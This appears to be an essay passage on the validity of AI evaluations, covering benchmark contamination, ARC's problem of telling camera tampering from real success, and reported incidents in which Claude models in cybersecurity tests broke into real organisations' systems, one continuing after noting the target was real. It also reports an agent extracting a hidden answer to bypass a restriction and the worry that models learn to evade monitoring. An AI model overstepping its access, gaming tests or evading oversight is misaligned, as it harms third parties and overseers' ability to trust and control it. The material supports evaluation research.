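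The phenomenon that testers want to measure is distinct from the task and the scoring rule. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of word problems from school mathematics, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning in several steps. The task is to answer the problems, and the rule is that the final answer must match the correct one exactly. A computer can apply this rule perfectly even if the score is a poor measure of reasoning. Language models have scored significantly lower on new problems like those in GSM8K than on the originals, probably because their training data included some of the originals.

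The choice of problems can also make a score misleading, as it would if we tested the adder only on pairs of numbers that produce no carry. If a benchmark reuses an exam that students took without calculators, the examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a language model's score on such an exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

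A review of benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024 found that about 78 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the phenomenon, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review's scope excluded many benchmarks that companies publish themselves.

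Bean and colleagues say that for many phenomena, how a language model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. Whether the method matters depends on the word testers use for the ability. A calculator adds if it gives the correct sums, whatever its circuit does in between. But most people would not say somebody who recites a memorised answer has reasoned, so the word "reasoning" rules out certain mechanisms. A tester who claims that a language model can reason is therefore making a claim about its mechanism, even if the only evidence is a list of correct answers.

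Researchers can find some wrong labels by comparing benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in similar orders, and each should agree less closely with benchmarks of something else. BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, consists of questions about people from different social groups. Ranking the models by their accuracy on BBQ gave an order closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. A company that reports a better BBQ score may therefore have improved its model's reasoning without reducing its bias.

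More generally, benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same ability did. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety property often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues interpret the second result cautiously, because two benchmarks can define a word like "bias" differently and both be valid. Their method can cast doubt on a label but can't identify the mechanism that produced the scores.

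### Two mechanisms behind one good-looking prediction

Pfungst found a test that could distinguish a horse that adds from one that watches people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has asked whether in some cases nobody could find such a test. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an imaginary AI system that predicts what cameras will show after each possible action, then chooses an action that leads to pictures of smiling people. That action might make people happy, or it might tamper with the cameras so that they show a convincing fake. The people watching the screens would be satisfied either way, and the system may choose tampering if it is easier.

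ARC hoped the two mechanisms would look different in the system's internal activity, so that people could catch the tampering by examining it. To see how this could fail, ARC considered the Fermat test for prime numbers. If n is prime and a is any smaller number, then aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. To test n, a computer picks a at random and checks whether the remainders match. The number 91, which is 7 × 13, passes when a is 3 but fails when a is 2, because 2⁹¹ leaves a remainder of 37 instead of 2. A second try is usually enough to expose a number that isn't prime.

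A few numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17:

1. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p.
2. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three divide 560.
3. So for each of these primes that doesn't divide a, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, and a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a.
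4. If one of the primes does divide a, then both a and a⁵⁶¹ leave a remainder of 0 when divided by it.
5. Since a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder for 3, 11 and 17, they also do for 561.

A prime passes the Fermat test because it has no smaller factors, while 561, a Carmichael number, passes because of a coincidence among its factors. Somebody who knew only this test and searched for a large prime with some additional property might find a Carmichael number without knowing it. In ARC's comparison, passing the test corresponds to pictures of smiling people, being prime corresponds to people who are really happy, and being a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering.

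Mathematicians have better tests than the Fermat test. For example, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 can't be prime. But people knew the Fermat test long before they had the stronger tests, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the stronger ones from it automatically. Developers could likewise have an AI system that makes excellent predictions but no method for telling which mechanism produced a good prediction. If no efficient method existed, studying the system's internal activity would not reveal the tampering either.

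The post's author knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently, but guessed that there was only about a 20 per cent chance of a general result that would rule out such cases and prevent undetected tampering. ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case, so even one strange counterexample matters to it. Most evaluators have an easier job. In METR's tests, passing the hidden tests corresponded to the smiling faces, and reviewers could often tell honest work from cheating by reading what the agent had done.

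ARC's attempt to detect good results produced by the wrong mechanism is now "mostly on the back burner", according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which an ARC researcher speaks only for himself. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC is instead trying to calculate how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The researcher describes the guiding rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

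The researcher illustrates the rule by estimating an average score for the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 numbers has 520 that score +1 and 480 that score −1. An ordinary sampler divides the surplus of 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. ARC's method starts from an argument that the two scores should balance and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It therefore divides the surplus by 2³⁰, which gives almost exactly zero. The researcher accepts that this would work badly if the starting argument were wrong.

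The rule seems too strict for an ordinary product, because a fair random sample is good evidence about an average. But ARC worries that training has shaped a network to look good to the people who test it. The researcher allows sampling to find out what users ask, since nobody has trained the users to pass a test. ARC's calculations work for simple networks with typical random weights, but ARC has not yet shown that they can work for a trained language model.

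### Acts that need no reader

A route, a forecast or a sum is a sign, and it has little effect until somebody reads it. The route A–C–B–D takes nobody to a closed road unless a driver follows it. But an agent's output can be a command, such as one to delete a file. Another program then responds to the pattern of characters and deletes the file, even if no person reads the command. A fuel injection circuit also acts without a reader, but engineers connected it to one engine, whereas an agent may be able to send commands to any computer its network reaches.

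The command's effect on the receiving computer is mechanical, but whether the command is part of an exercise or a break-in depends on who owns that computer and what the owner has allowed. An engineer could measure every voltage in two identical computers without learning that one is a practice target and the other belongs to a stranger. People still need an interpreted description to say what an agent has done, but the agent can do harm before they agree on one.

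Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which this difference was critical. The testers asked versions of Claude to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. They told the models the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environment had left it connected. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude models gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the access.

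Smith's simulation of Bangalore could represent the city while sealed in a lead vault, with no connection to it. The testers told the models that their environment was a simulation, but it was connected to the outside world. The instructions were therefore false, and a model that acted on them could affect things outside the test.

Anthropic argues that "the line between an aligned action and a harmful one" depends on how the model understands its situation. (An aligned action is one that fits what people intended.) This combines two judgments that should be separate. The organisations suffered a breach whatever the models' internal states represented, but those states matter for predicting what the models would do next time. An agent that mistakes a real company's computer for a practice target may stop once it has better information, but an agent that represents the company correctly and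 carries on anyway will not.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real system, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

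A model's written reasoning is useful evidence about what its states represented, but it can misdescribe the mechanism, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition apparently did. A model may write "this is a simulation" because the evidence points that way, or because training has rewarded conclusions that let it finish the task. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The later judgment also covered a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

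In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, only 1 per cent of the model's blocks of reasoning raised the possibility that its target belonged to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79 per cent of its answers described the target as built for the exercise, and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise.

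These answers fit the reasoning recorded during the run, which makes the explanation more credible. If researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to stand for "practice target", they could test the explanation further by suppressing the pattern and seeing whether the agent stopped. METR has begun its own investigation, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says will initially last eight weeks and include interviews with employees who may share confidential information.

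### Matching the description to the question

People who use test results usually want the answer to one of four questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Description needed | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did it do the task? | Interpreted, with the task stated exactly | The result, checked by someone who knows what the user wanted |
| Will it do the task under new conditions? | Interpreted, plus an account of the mechanism | Tests that change the conditions on which the mechanism might depend |
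| Is it dangerous? | Both, plus a description of what the system is connected to | Tests of what it can do, records of what it does, and checks on its surroundings |
| Does it understand? | Depends on the theory of understanding | No score by itself |

An automatic score isn't enough to answer even the first question. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it against fixed tests. Code that passes every test may still be too badly organised to maintain, and a customer who has to maintain it would say the agent hasn't finished.

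An evaluator assessing danger may need to score the same run in two ways. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer, it failed the software task but showed that it could get around a restriction. Recording only the failure makes the system look less capable and omits evidence of a dangerous ability. The run is also evidence about what the system tends to do when nobody has asked it to cheat, although METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often it cheats.

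Rare harms are hard to find by testing alone. If an agent causes serious harm in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.3 per cent and n at 1,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. So a thousand harmless runs can't reasonably exclude a rate of 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 harmful runs in a million. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Testers can't take that for granted, because METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

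METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect this behaviour, it would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. This is especially so because OpenAI avoids training the model on its written reasoning, and such training might teach the model to hide its intentions. But METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since training might have either removed the bad behaviour or taught the model to evade monitoring. This is a practical version of ARC's problem. METR says a traditional test before release can't resolve it, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

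More test runs won't settle what "understanding" means, but testers can still look for particular abilities that people associate with it. In one run, for example, Anthropic's research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, which is some of what Smith would expect from a system with judgment. But one run can't show how reliably such an agent stops, which someone deciding whether to let it work unattended needs to know.
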